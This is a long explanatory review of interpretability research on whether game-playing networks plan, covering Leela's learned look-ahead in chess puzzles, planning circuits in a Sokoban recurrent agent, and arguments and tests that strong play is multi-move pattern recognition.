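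The filter makes the results less general. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, usually because the solver has sacrificed a piece there, compared with 47% in the original collection. The puzzles were unusually tactical even before filtering, and Jenner's impression is that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions. Much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, and these puzzles provide little evidence about how it makes them.

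The requirement that Leela solve the puzzles seems to have mattered less. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments on 8,648 puzzles that Leela solves at an intermediate layer but not in its final output, the effects were only somewhat smaller. They did not include puzzles that no layer had solved.

### Patching an empty square

The first experiment uses activation patching with slightly altered positions. The researchers wanted changes that ruin the best move for a reason a shallow player would miss. A large alteration would change activations everywhere and reveal nothing specific. An obvious one, such as a new enemy pawn guarding g6, would engage both simple rules and any look-ahead.

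For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred variants by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept those that cut Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but hardly affected how the weak network rated that move. From these it picked the variant that changed the weak network's preferences least. In the knight puzzle, the change is on h6, where a piece would block the rook's path from h4 to the king and prevent the mate.

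The researchers then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations of one square at one layer with those from the altered position. They measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell. For a move with probability $p$, the log odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the knight puzzle, patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, as expected, because the two positions differ only there. Patching g6 has the largest effect in the late layers, also as expected, because the network computes the score of the knight move partly from that square. In the middle layers, however, h4 becomes important, even though it is empty and no piece will reach it until the third ply.

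The pattern holds on average across the 22,500 puzzles. At layer 10, patching the follow-up square lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88. Patching whichever other square had the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the first move's target and any altered squares, lowered them by an average of only 0.55. The figures below show how such reductions affect moves with different starting probabilities, including the 71% that Sandmann and colleagues report for the knight move.

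| Fall in log odds | Move that started at 50% | Move that started at 71% | Move that started at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (strongest other square) | 37% | 58% | 84% |
| 1.50 | 18% | 35% | 67% |
| 1.88 (follow-up square) | 13% | 27% | 58% |

A typical patch on the follow-up square would thus make Leela abandon a move it only narrowly preferred, but not one it strongly preferred.

The effects also vary a lot around the average. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, Jenner said that the effects tend to be large where they appear, but that some puzzles show none. The team looked at some of these puzzles by hand and could explain away the missing effect case by case, though Jenner allowed that this needn't convince readers.

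The square of the opponent's reply did not show a similar effect. The researchers suggest that the replies may have been too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse. Both explanations are plausible, but the result still leaves a gap in the evidence for search, because a search has to take the opponent's replies into account.

### The link from the future move to the present one

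If the network uses information stored on h4 to decide on a move to g6, the attention heads in its transformer must carry that information there. Each of Leela's 360 heads computes 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, which set how much information one square receives from the other. The researchers patched the heads one at a time, and one head, which they call L12H12 (layer 12, head 12), had a much larger average effect than any other.

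In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 weights was the one carrying information from the follow-up square to the first move's target square. In the knight puzzle, this is the link from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information backward in time, from a later move to an earlier one.

They tested this by setting that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, enough to take a move from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so general damage from changing one of them probably doesn't explain the drop. The timing also fits the patching results, in which the follow-up square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's target square matters more after layer 12.

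But in most puzzles the effect was smaller than 1.5, so L12H12 can't be the whole mechanism. In the knight puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens and found that at layer 8 the network still favored a rook move that attacks the black queen. The knight move ranked first at layer 9, with a probability of 14.7%, and reached 53.1% at layer 12. Something before L12H12 must have raised it to first place.

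The researchers also looked for heads that work out the consequences of future moves. Some of Leela's heads connect squares in the pattern of a particular piece's legal moves. By inspecting examples, the team identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the network computes the consequences of a rook landing on h4, it might use the rook heads.

To test this, they blocked information from leaving the follow-up square, but only in the heads for the piece that would land there. They left the link back to the piece's starting square intact so that the network could still represent the move itself. In the knight puzzle, this would mean blocking the rook heads from carrying information from h4 to any square except d4, which should hide that a rook on h4 gives mate. The actual test used only puzzles with lines longer than three plies, so that the follow-up always had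 further consequences.

The log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Cutting the same links in heads for other pieces, or cutting the links from a random square, had little effect. The drop therefore depends on both the future square and the piece that will stand on it. Piece heads probably also track simpler facts, such as which squares a rook attacks now, but that alone would not explain why an empty square matters so much.

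Jenner and colleagues also repeated the measurements using the value output's estimated probability of winning instead of the policy output's probability for the best move, and got similar results. This is a limited check because the two outputs share nearly all of the network.

### Reading the follow-up from the activations

To find out what information the follow-up square holds, the researchers trained a probe to predict White's follow-up move. They modeled it on the way L12H12 computes its weights. Write $h_y$ for the activations of square $y$ at a given layer, $t_1$ for the target square of the first ply and $t_3$ for that of the third. The probe estimates

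$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$ are learned, and the softmax turns the scores of the 64 squares into probabilities. The probe compares each square's activations with those of the first move's target square and picks the square with the highest score. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece comes from.

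The team trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the follow-up square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. Random guessing among the 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time. The same probe reached 15% when trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. This is a more informative baseline because even a random network passes on some information about the position, and a probe can learn from it where follow-up moves tend to land. The gap between 15% and 92% must come from what Leela learned in training.

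The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that have a single forced line and that Leela solves, and the probe receives the correct first move as input. In ordinary positions, the move after next is often impossible to predict, even in principle.

The researchers also did not show that the network uses the pattern of activations that the probe reads. Jenner told Filan that subtracting this pattern often harmed Leela's play, but that random changes could harm it just as much. The team had no result in which adding a pattern for a different future move predictably changed the network's present move. The claim that the network uses what the probe reads is therefore an inference from the separate patching and ablation experiments.

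### Weaker results when the squares differ

In the knight puzzle, the knight lands on g6 and the pawn captures it, so the first two plies share a target square. The same is true in 83% of the selected puzzles, and the averages mostly reflect those cases. Jenner and colleagues separately analyzed the remaining 17%, where the opponent replies on a different square. Most of the effects kept the same general shape but were much weaker.

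L12H12 was an exception, because the pattern itself changed. In these puzzles, zeroing the link from the follow-up square to the first move's target had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights together. The head may have a different, less important function in such positions. The researchers also tested whether the head instead carried information from the follow-up square to the square of the opponent's reply, but cutting that link had an even smaller effect.

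Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles more finely and found the same divide. Among three-ply puzzles, patching L12H12 lowered the log odds by 0.73 when the first two moves shared a square and the third went to a different one. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head stood out. Cruz also found that the link from the follow-up square mattered more in puzzles that end in mate. The knight puzzle, the paper's main example, has both features, so it belongs to the class where this mechanism is strongest.

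Jenner and colleagues suggest that some of the parts they found may specialize in sacrifices. In other positions, the network could still look ahead by spreading the work over many heads, which patching one head at a time would miss, but the experiments don't show that it does. They provide good evidence of look-ahead in sacrifices and much weaker evidence of it in other tactics.

### What the researchers do not claim

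Jenner and colleagues claim that, in many tactically complex positions, Leela represents future moves along the best line and uses them to choose its present move. They do not claim that it searches. Every puzzle in their experiments has a single clearly best line, and they do not test whether the network compares that line with others. Jenner's post describes how a network could look ahead without searching. It might follow one promising line and, if that line turned out badly, fall back on a move that generally seems safe.

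The experiments also don't show which direction the computation runs in. The network might start from a promising rook mate on h4 and work back to the knight sacrifice that makes it possible. Or it might start from candidate first moves and rate each by its best continuation. Either process would make h4 important and the follow-up readable.

Jenner suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, and described to Filan an unpublished test on a few puzzles where either of two first moves began a mating sequence. When the team disrupted one move, the network still rated the position as winning. When they disrupted both, the rating dropped by more than the two separate effects combined. A network that takes the better of two options would behave this way, but the team never found a reliable way to collect enough such puzzles for a proper experiment. Cruz later tested positions with two good lines,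 as well as lines of up to seven plies.

A commenter on Jenner's post raised the more basic objection that the network may simply have learned to recognize multi-move patterns, which would also require it to register whether a rook can safely reach h4. Jenner replied that pattern recognition and general look-ahead lie on a spectrum, and placed Leela somewhere in the middle. The strongest support for that placement is that the same few attention heads matter across many different positions.

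How often the network looks ahead is also unknown. In the interview with Filan, Jenner guessed that it always looks ahead to some extent, because a network probably can't switch off a mechanism completely, but that simpler rules often determine the move first. If he is right, removing the look-ahead would change nothing in those positions, so an ablation experiment could not distinguish them from positions where the network never looked ahead.

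## The case that a Sokoban agent learned to plan

Leela has to fit any look-ahead into a single forward pass. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban can spread any look-ahead over more steps, because it repeats its computation several times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move. Sokoban also has no opponent and simpler rules than chess. Researchers have read whole plans out of this network and described many of the weights that produce them.

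### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. It can push only one box at a time and can't pull them, so many mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and a box at the entrance to a corridor can block the agent from everything behind it. The agent may make dozens of moves before such a mistake shows. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 area, and the agent has about 120 steps to solve each one.

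*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its training is model-free, and it learns only from rewards, mainly for getting boxes onto targets and finishing the level. It has no simulator to query, and no search program runs on top of it.

The most studied version has three layers. Each layer stores 32 activations for every square of the board, so the network's memory has the same layout as the puzzle. A layer updates each square using kernels, which are small grids of weights that cover the square and its eight neighbors, and it uses the same kernels everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each round is called a tick. Most information can travel only one square per layer update, although each layer also receives a summary of the whole board.

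This network solved 99% of levels it had not seen in training. Guez and colleagues called it a planner because it generalized to new levels, learned from relatively little data and did better when it had extra time to compute before its first move. But a large collection of learned rules might produce the same behavior.

### What would count as planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC for evidence. They set three conditions for planning:

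- The agent forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
- It evaluates these plans by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

This standard is stricter than look-ahead but slightly less strict than search, because an agent could meet it by repairing a single plan without comparing it with another.

### Reading the plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, so they tested two concepts. The first is whether the agent will step onto a given square again and, if so, from which direction. The second is whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers labeled each square according to what the agent went on to do.

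They then trained linear probes to predict these labels. The smallest probe uses only the 32 activations that one layer stores for one square. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself. Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, a probe that always answered "never" would have high accuracy. They therefore used the macro F1 score, which is the average of separate scores for the five answers. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both misses and false alarms. The ranges below cover the three layers.

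| What the probe reads | Score for agent steps | Score for box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square of the network's activations | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| A 3-by-3 patch of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| A 3-by-3 patch of the activations | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, since a single square reveals almost nothing about boxes elsewhere. The 3-by-3 probes are more informative because the wider view doubles the baseline's score but adds little to the score of a probe that reads activations. The activations at each square apparently already contain most of the information the network needs from the surrounding board.

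The agent's plan seems to be organized by location, with a direction for each square, more than by time step. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes took a layer's activations for the whole board as input and had 64 times as many parameters as the one-square probes, but they did only a little better than their baseline.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar maps in another DRC. The researchers tested this DRC on hard levels, which an agent can't solve by greedily pushing the nearest box. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy.

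### How the plan grows and changes

Bush and colleagues decoded the plan after successive ticks to see how it developed. Short chains of arrows appear at the boxes and grow forward, while others start at the targets and grow backward. When two chains meet, they form a complete route. Several chains can grow during the same tick.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes from cases where the plans change before the agent acts on them. In one level, the network's early plan takes a box down a corridor along the shortest route to a target. This would block the corridor and leave the agent unable to get behind the box to finish pushing it. Within a few ticks, a longer route replaces the arrows through the corridor. In other levels, the early plan sends two boxes to the same target, and the network then redirects one of them.

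The researchers also changed some levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network formed a new route around it. When they removed a wall and opened a shortcut, the network sometimes switched to the shortcut and sometimes kept its old plan, whereas a full search would have found the shortcut every time. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop working on them.

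The researchers chose these examples, mostly from levels they had designed by hand. The examples show that plans improve, but not how the network detects a bad one. A recent attempt to rediscover the results provides no independent support for growth from both ends. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it planned, without showing them the earlier findings. The teams recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings into which Du and Chung had divided the original paper, but not that growth pattern. They were better at decoding future actions than at explaining how the network used them. Stephen Chung also co-wrote the original paper, which may have been in the AI models' training data. Later work on the network's weights provides much better support for growth from both ends.

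### Making the agent follow a different plan

Bush and colleagues edited the plan to test whether it influences the agent's behavior. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route.

The researchers steered the network with the directions that their probes had learned for each answer. They added the "never" direction along the short route and the direction for the appropriate movement at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random directions of similar size.

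| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe directions | Agent's path, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, probably because many kinds of disturbance along the short route can keep the agent from taking it. Their results also varied widely between sets of random directions. Still, edits using the probe directions succeeded much more often on average at every layer, and the plans decoded afterwards showed the long route.

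The result of a further experiment is harder to explain as disturbance. In another 200 levels, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it straight onto the target blocks the way to a second box. The agent failed all of these levels unless it had extra time before moving. When the researchers supplied the missing part of a good plan, by editing the agent's activations to represent that it would step into the corridor, it could solve levels that it would otherwise have failed.

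In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tried more precise edits on hard levels. They succeeded in changing the direction of a single box push 49% of the time, or 82.5% if they counted a success when any of the three other directions worked. Edits that would have left a box stuck tended to fail. If the researchers stopped editing partway through a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. The same kind of edit to the agent's own steps worked only 7% of the time, or 21% by the more generous count. The plan seems to consist mainly of box pushes, with the agent's walking following from them.

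### The weights that build a route

Probes can't show how the network draws its arrows, so Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied its weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that many of the network's 96 channels can be read without a probe. A channel is one of the 32 activations in a layer, viewed across the whole board. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will be pushed right.

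The researchers classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which hold future moves of the boxes or the agent. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others the moves after that, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times. When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

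The network starts a route by activating path channels next to boxes and targets. Extension kernels then lengthen it. If a box on one square will go right, it will land on the next square to the right, so one kernel activates "box right" there too. Another kernel extends a route backward from a target. Weaker kernels make turns, so routes run straight until something blocks them.

When a route runs into a wall, the value there becomes negative. The extension kernels spread this negative value back along the route, just as they spread positive values, and so erase the part that led to the wall. Different directions on the same square also suppress one another, leaving the strongest one active. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression, two routes for the same box both stayed active.

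To test the erasing mechanism, the team made negative values at walls positive. In one large level, the network then drew a route through a wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped a neighboring part of the route from fading in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels also do other things, such as suppress rival directions.

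### One short path by hand

In a simplified example of this mechanism, a box stands two squares above and two squares to the left of its target. The agent could try pushing it down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. A wall directly above the target blocks the third push of the second route.

We give each push a value and update all the values together. A push's new value is its old value plus the values of the pushes just before and after it on the route, limited to between −2 and 1. The first push of each route starts at 1 because of the box. The last push of the open route starts at 1 because of the target, which can't start a push from the wall. When a route reaches the impossible push, that push takes the value −2 and keeps it. These rules and numbers are only illustrative, since the real network has many channels and learned weights.

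| Update | Open route: down, down, right, right | Blocked route: right, right, down into the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, −2 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, −2 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, −1, −2 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, −2, −2 |

The open route grows from both ends, so it is complete after one update. It would need three if it grew only from the box. On the blocked route, the value of the second push falls from 1 to 0 at the third update because the sum is now 1 + 1 − 2. By the fifth update, the negative value has reached the box. The box's square now has a value of 1 for down and 0 for right, so the agent chooses down and goes to stand above the box.

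### How far this counts as search

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They found a plan that changed over time, but no sign that the network held several plans at once or stored a value for each. How much extra thinking helped on a level was also unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine there.

The path channels weaken this conclusion. Two routes for a box can be active together, and the network keeps one and suppresses the other. The activations act somewhat like values, since targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it, but they don't measure the route's length. In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer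 route three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one.

The network therefore favors the route that connects first, which is usually the shortest because routes grow at a limited speed. But its training reward includes a small penalty for every step. The researchers describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. In this test, that goal differs harmlessly from the one it was trained on. The description is plausible for routes, but it depends on treating the activations as values.

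Each kernel is a learned reflex covering only nine squares, which could be read as support for recognition, but the network applies these reflexes repeatedly to build routes it has never seen. It trained only on 10-by-10 boards, counting the outer walls. To run it on boards of other sizes, the researchers had to replace its final stage with a small probe that chooses the next move. With the probe, the network solved zigzag levels up to 15 by 15. On larger boards, its routes faded before they were complete. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend routes by 1.2, it solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. A store of familiar positions would be unlikely to improve in this way.

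The network therefore searches, in a limited sense, when it chooses a route for one box. It generates alternatives, tests them against the board and keeps one. Nobody has shown that it compares complete solutions to a level. The researchers can't yet explain what determines when it switches from one box to another, or why an apparently irrelevant change, such as moving the agent by one square, sometimes changes its plan.

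### Why Sokoban and this network suit planning

Sokoban makes planning unusually easy to learn. The whole board is visible, nothing happens by chance, and each push affects only nearby squares. An agent can plan forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, whereas in many other tasks it is unclear which final state to work back from. Because some mistakes are permanent, it is also valuable to have a plan before the first push.

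The network's design suits these features. Its activations follow the layout of the board, and a kernel that learns what a push does on one square can apply that everywhere. In tests by Guez and colleagues, the DRC solved 99% of levels, while a similar recurrent network without the grid layout solved 74%. Designs with built-in planning methods solved 56% to 84%.

Recurrence helps but may not be necessary. A ResNet, a deep network with no memory between moves, solved 96% of levels in the same tests. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 blocks of layers and found early signs that it also planned. Probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth block and probes for agent steps until about the sixteenth, so the network may plan where to push the boxes before it plans the agent's route. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more DRCs they trained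 separately, but they did not test whether other designs build their plans the same way.

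## The case that strong play is learned recognition

A chess network could also play well by recognizing patterns it stored during training. Some of these patterns would span several plies and could produce the same internal signs that Jenner and colleagues took as evidence of look-ahead. The pseudonymous author p.b. made this argument about Leela on the online forum LessWrong soon after their study appeared.

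### Patterns several plies long

In *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, p.b. explains how a network could learn the knight sacrifice on g6 without looking ahead. It first learns that the move is often good when the black king stands on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a white rook or queen can reach the h-file. At this stage it also sacrifices the knight in positions where the idea fails, until further training adds the exceptions. The sacrifice doesn't work if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the mate, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4, where the rook has to land. p.b. calls the result a multi-move pattern because its output is a single move, but its conditions involve squares that only matter several plies later.

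A network that uses this pattern must track whether h4 is available. If researchers overwrite the activations on h4, the network loses that information and becomes less likely to play the sacrifice, as happened in the patching experiments. A probe could also decode the follow-up from the pattern alone. p.b. concludes that such methods can't separate recognition from look-ahead even in principle, since any network that handles these positions correctly must process the same information.

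The argument works well for a single type of position, but it has more trouble with the finding that the same few attention heads matter across many different positions, because separately stored patterns would have no obvious reason to share them. p.b. answers that patterns can share general components, such as one that works out which squares a bishop can reach. On this view, the important question is whether the network can combine those components in ways that training never covered. Suppose no training game had included a piece blocking the rook's mate. A network that relied on recognition might detect that the bishop can reach h6 and still sacrifice the knight, because nothing in training connected the bishop's move to the sacrifice failing. A network that looked ahead would reach the position after the rook move and find the block.

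p.b. proposed a way to test this. Researchers would train a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate, but remove one tactical motif from the mate-prediction data only. The network would still know every move of the combination. If it could look ahead, it could follow those moves and see the mate, whereas a pure recognizer would miss it. Jenner expected the mate prediction to survive the removal of a narrow motif in any case, because the two outputs would share most of their computation. If so, success in this test would not establish look-ahead.

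### Imitating an engine without its search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) showed how well a network could play chess by imitating an engine that searches. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, with a twentieth of a second per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates for about 530 million positions, which would have taken 24 years without running the engine in parallel.

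Their largest transformer had 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It read a position $s$ and a move $a$, and predicted which of 128 ranges Stockfish's estimate would fall into. To choose a move, the program ran the network once for every legal move and picked

$$\hat{a}(s) = \arg\max_a \hat{Q}_\theta(s,a)$$

where $\hat{Q}_\theta(s,a)$ is the expected chance of winning according to the network. The program therefore compared its own next moves, but never played out an opponent's reply. Ruoss and colleagues entered it in a tournament with other programs and gave each program 10,000 Lichess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the program found the whole sequence of moves.

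| Program | Tree search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

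The transformer nearly matched AlphaZero with search on puzzles but was rated about 400 points below the Stockfish version it had imitated. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so it couldn't have memorized the answers. Ruoss and colleagues infer that it learned an approximation of Stockfish's algorithm, and that such networks are more than "mere" pattern recognizers. But a network could recognize familiar patterns in new positions, just as human masters recognize chunks in positions they have never seen.

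Ruoss and colleagues suggested that a transformer might run successive steps of a search in successive layers, so deeper networks might search further. Among smaller models with the same number of parameters, puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with eight layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. A commenter on the post about Jenner and colleagues' study read this plateau as a sign that such networks learn only shallow look-ahead. The plateau also fits learned recognition, but it is only weak evidence because the deeper networks had narrower layers, which may have cancelled the benefit of extra steps.

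### Errors and the rating dispute

Some of the transformer's errors came from its training setup. Its input was only the current position, so it couldn't detect when a repeated position was about to allow a draw. Ruoss and colleagues had also labeled every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three scored no better than a mate in five, and the program could switch from one winning plan to another without completing either. As a workaround, when its five best moves all scored above 99%, the program ran Stockfish and played Stockfish's top move if Stockfish also rated the five as winning. These errors reveal little about recognition, since even a network that looked ahead would have had no basis for choosing the shorter mate.

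The program's occasional tactical mistakes, which a chess master noticed when reviewing its games, are more informative. One would expect such mistakes when a move fits a familiar pattern but fails because of an unusual detail. But shallow or unreliable look-ahead would produce similar mistakes.

The program's strength was in dispute. Its blitz rating on Lichess reached 2895 against humans but only 2299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggested that humans resign lost games while bots play on and sometimes avoid defeat, and that bots punish tactical mistakes more severely. They also suggested that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable.

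A LessWrong post, *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, questioned the researchers' description of the program as a grandmaster. The program's rating against humans came from about 150 games, all against people who chose to challenge a bot. The post's author also guessed that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points above the official ratings that determine chess titles. One of the researchers replied that the program had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and lost only two of 365 games against humans. The post's author then accepted the grandmaster claim.

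Blitz still makes a network without search look stronger against humans than slower games would, because extra time helps only the humans. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer the term "master" strength, noting that none of these networks has played humans in slow, classical games.

### Searchless chess since 2024

Stronger searchless networks already existed when Ruoss and colleagues first released their results. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reported that the project's latest networks solved more of the hardest puzzles than the DeepMind transformer. By May 2026, a Leela network described in *Chessformer* was rated 2374 on the same scale, 75 points above it, and used about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move. Strength alone doesn't show whether these networks recognize patterns or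 look ahead internally.

Unfamiliar positions offer a better test. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer of the same size on the DeepMind positions, using only Stockfish's best move as the label. They had it play Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Over 99% of its moves were still legal, so it had learned how the pieces move in a fairly general way. Its playing strength suffered more, dropping from 115 rating points above Stockfish at skill level 2 of 20 in ordinary chess to 124 points below it in Chess960.

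On Lichess, however, where the transformer played humans as well as bots, its ratings in standard chess and Chess960 were almost the same. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that humans also lose familiar patterns and memorized openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches as usual. This explanation fits the recognition view. But the transformer was much weaker than Leela, and a network with internal search would also play worse in Chess960 if it had learned to judge only familiar kinds of position.

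Miłosz and colleagues, writing in August 2026, tried to move a Leela network beyond imitation. Its training had taught it to predict which moves a search would visit most, which isn't quite the same as choosing the best move when no search will follow. They therefore let the network play itself without search for 2,000 training steps and rewarded it for winning. To keep it from settling on a few favorite moves, they added the penalty

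$$\sum_a p_a \ln\frac{p_a}{p'_a}$$

where $p_a$ is the probability that the original policy gave move $a$ and $p'_a$ is the probability that the new policy gives it. The penalty grows very large if the new policy almost abandons a move that the original considered promising.

After self-play training, the network's accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and the best version gained about 17 rating points. Training corrected about 41% of the errors where the original network had given the right move a probability above 30%, but none of the 390 where it had given the right move less than 5%. This looks more like reordering familiar candidates than learning to find new moves by calculation. But self-play can reward only moves that the network tries, so the training method may explain the pattern.

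When Miłosz and colleagues instead trained the network on puzzle solutions, its accuracy rose to 96.8% but its rating fell by 258 points. Solving puzzles and playing whole games are evidently different skills, so even good evidence that Leela looks ahead in puzzles wouldn't show that its overall strength depends on look-ahead.

### A test with composed problems

In September 2024, p.b. tested Leela on chess problems that people had composed as artistic puzzles. These positions seldom resemble real games, and their solutions are meant to be hard to guess. p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of a German chess composition association, and had 54,424 left after removing those with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish. In many of these, White was winning easily and the challenge was to find the fastest mate, which Leela had never trained to do. p.b. therefore kept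 only the 1,895 with a single winning move, including 1,274 forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

Leela chose the right first move in just over half of the problems. It did better on deep mates than on shallow ones, whereas a program that relied on search should find deep mates harder. With 30 legal moves per position, a mate in two involves up to 27,000 lines of play and a mate in three up to 24 million. Following only checks and captures would reduce these numbers, but longer mates would still require more search. p.b. suggests that composers of short problems have to put the surprise into the first move, which makes that move harder to guess.

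p.b. also looked at Leela's value output. A searcher that finds a forced mate knows that it has won, so its estimated chance of winning should jump towards 100%, even if it is far behind in material. Leela's estimate averaged about 40% when it chose the right move and 30% when it didn't. Among the problems it solved, the estimate didn't depend on the depth of the mate, but it fell to almost zero when White was far behind in material. Leela often seemed to choose the winning move without registering that it won.

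A rough calculation shows how little look-ahead these averages require. Suppose Leela saw the win in a share $q$ of the problems it solved and rated those at 100%, while it rated the others at 30%, like the problems it missed. Then

$$q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.4$$

and $q$ is about 0.14, or one solved problem in seven. The true share could be lower, because the solved problems may simply have had more favorable material. It could also be higher if Leela sometimes finds a winning line without becoming certain of it.

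Jenner replied that the problems may be too hard to show what Leela can do. In many of them, Leela may find the first move by luck, because the move looks natural for reasons unrelated to the solution. His own team had filtered its puzzles with a weaker network to avoid such cases. p.b. had considered such a filter but expected the opposite objection, that it would select problems such networks are bad at, and the test would then show that a larger network is bad at them too.

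This objection has some merit, but Jenner's filter would still help with the value comparison. If Leela detected the win when it found a difficult first move, its value estimates should be much higher for the solved problems left after filtering than for the missed ones. p.b. also suggested fine-tuning Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach mate, because a general look-ahead method should adapt quickly to the new goal. Jenner expected fine-tuning to beat training from scratch, but mostly because of something closer to pattern recognition.

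Later results weaken p.b.'s evidence from depth. Miłosz and colleagues tested the original network on forced mates from Lichess, most of them from a collection that Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) had used in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. The network had to find every move, which makes long mates harder for any player. But a mate in five becomes a mate in four after one correct move and a reply. Dividing the success rate for each length of mate by the rate for mates one move shorter therefore gives a rough estimate of how often the network finds the first move.

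| Length of mate | Whole solution correct | Estimated accuracy on first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75% |

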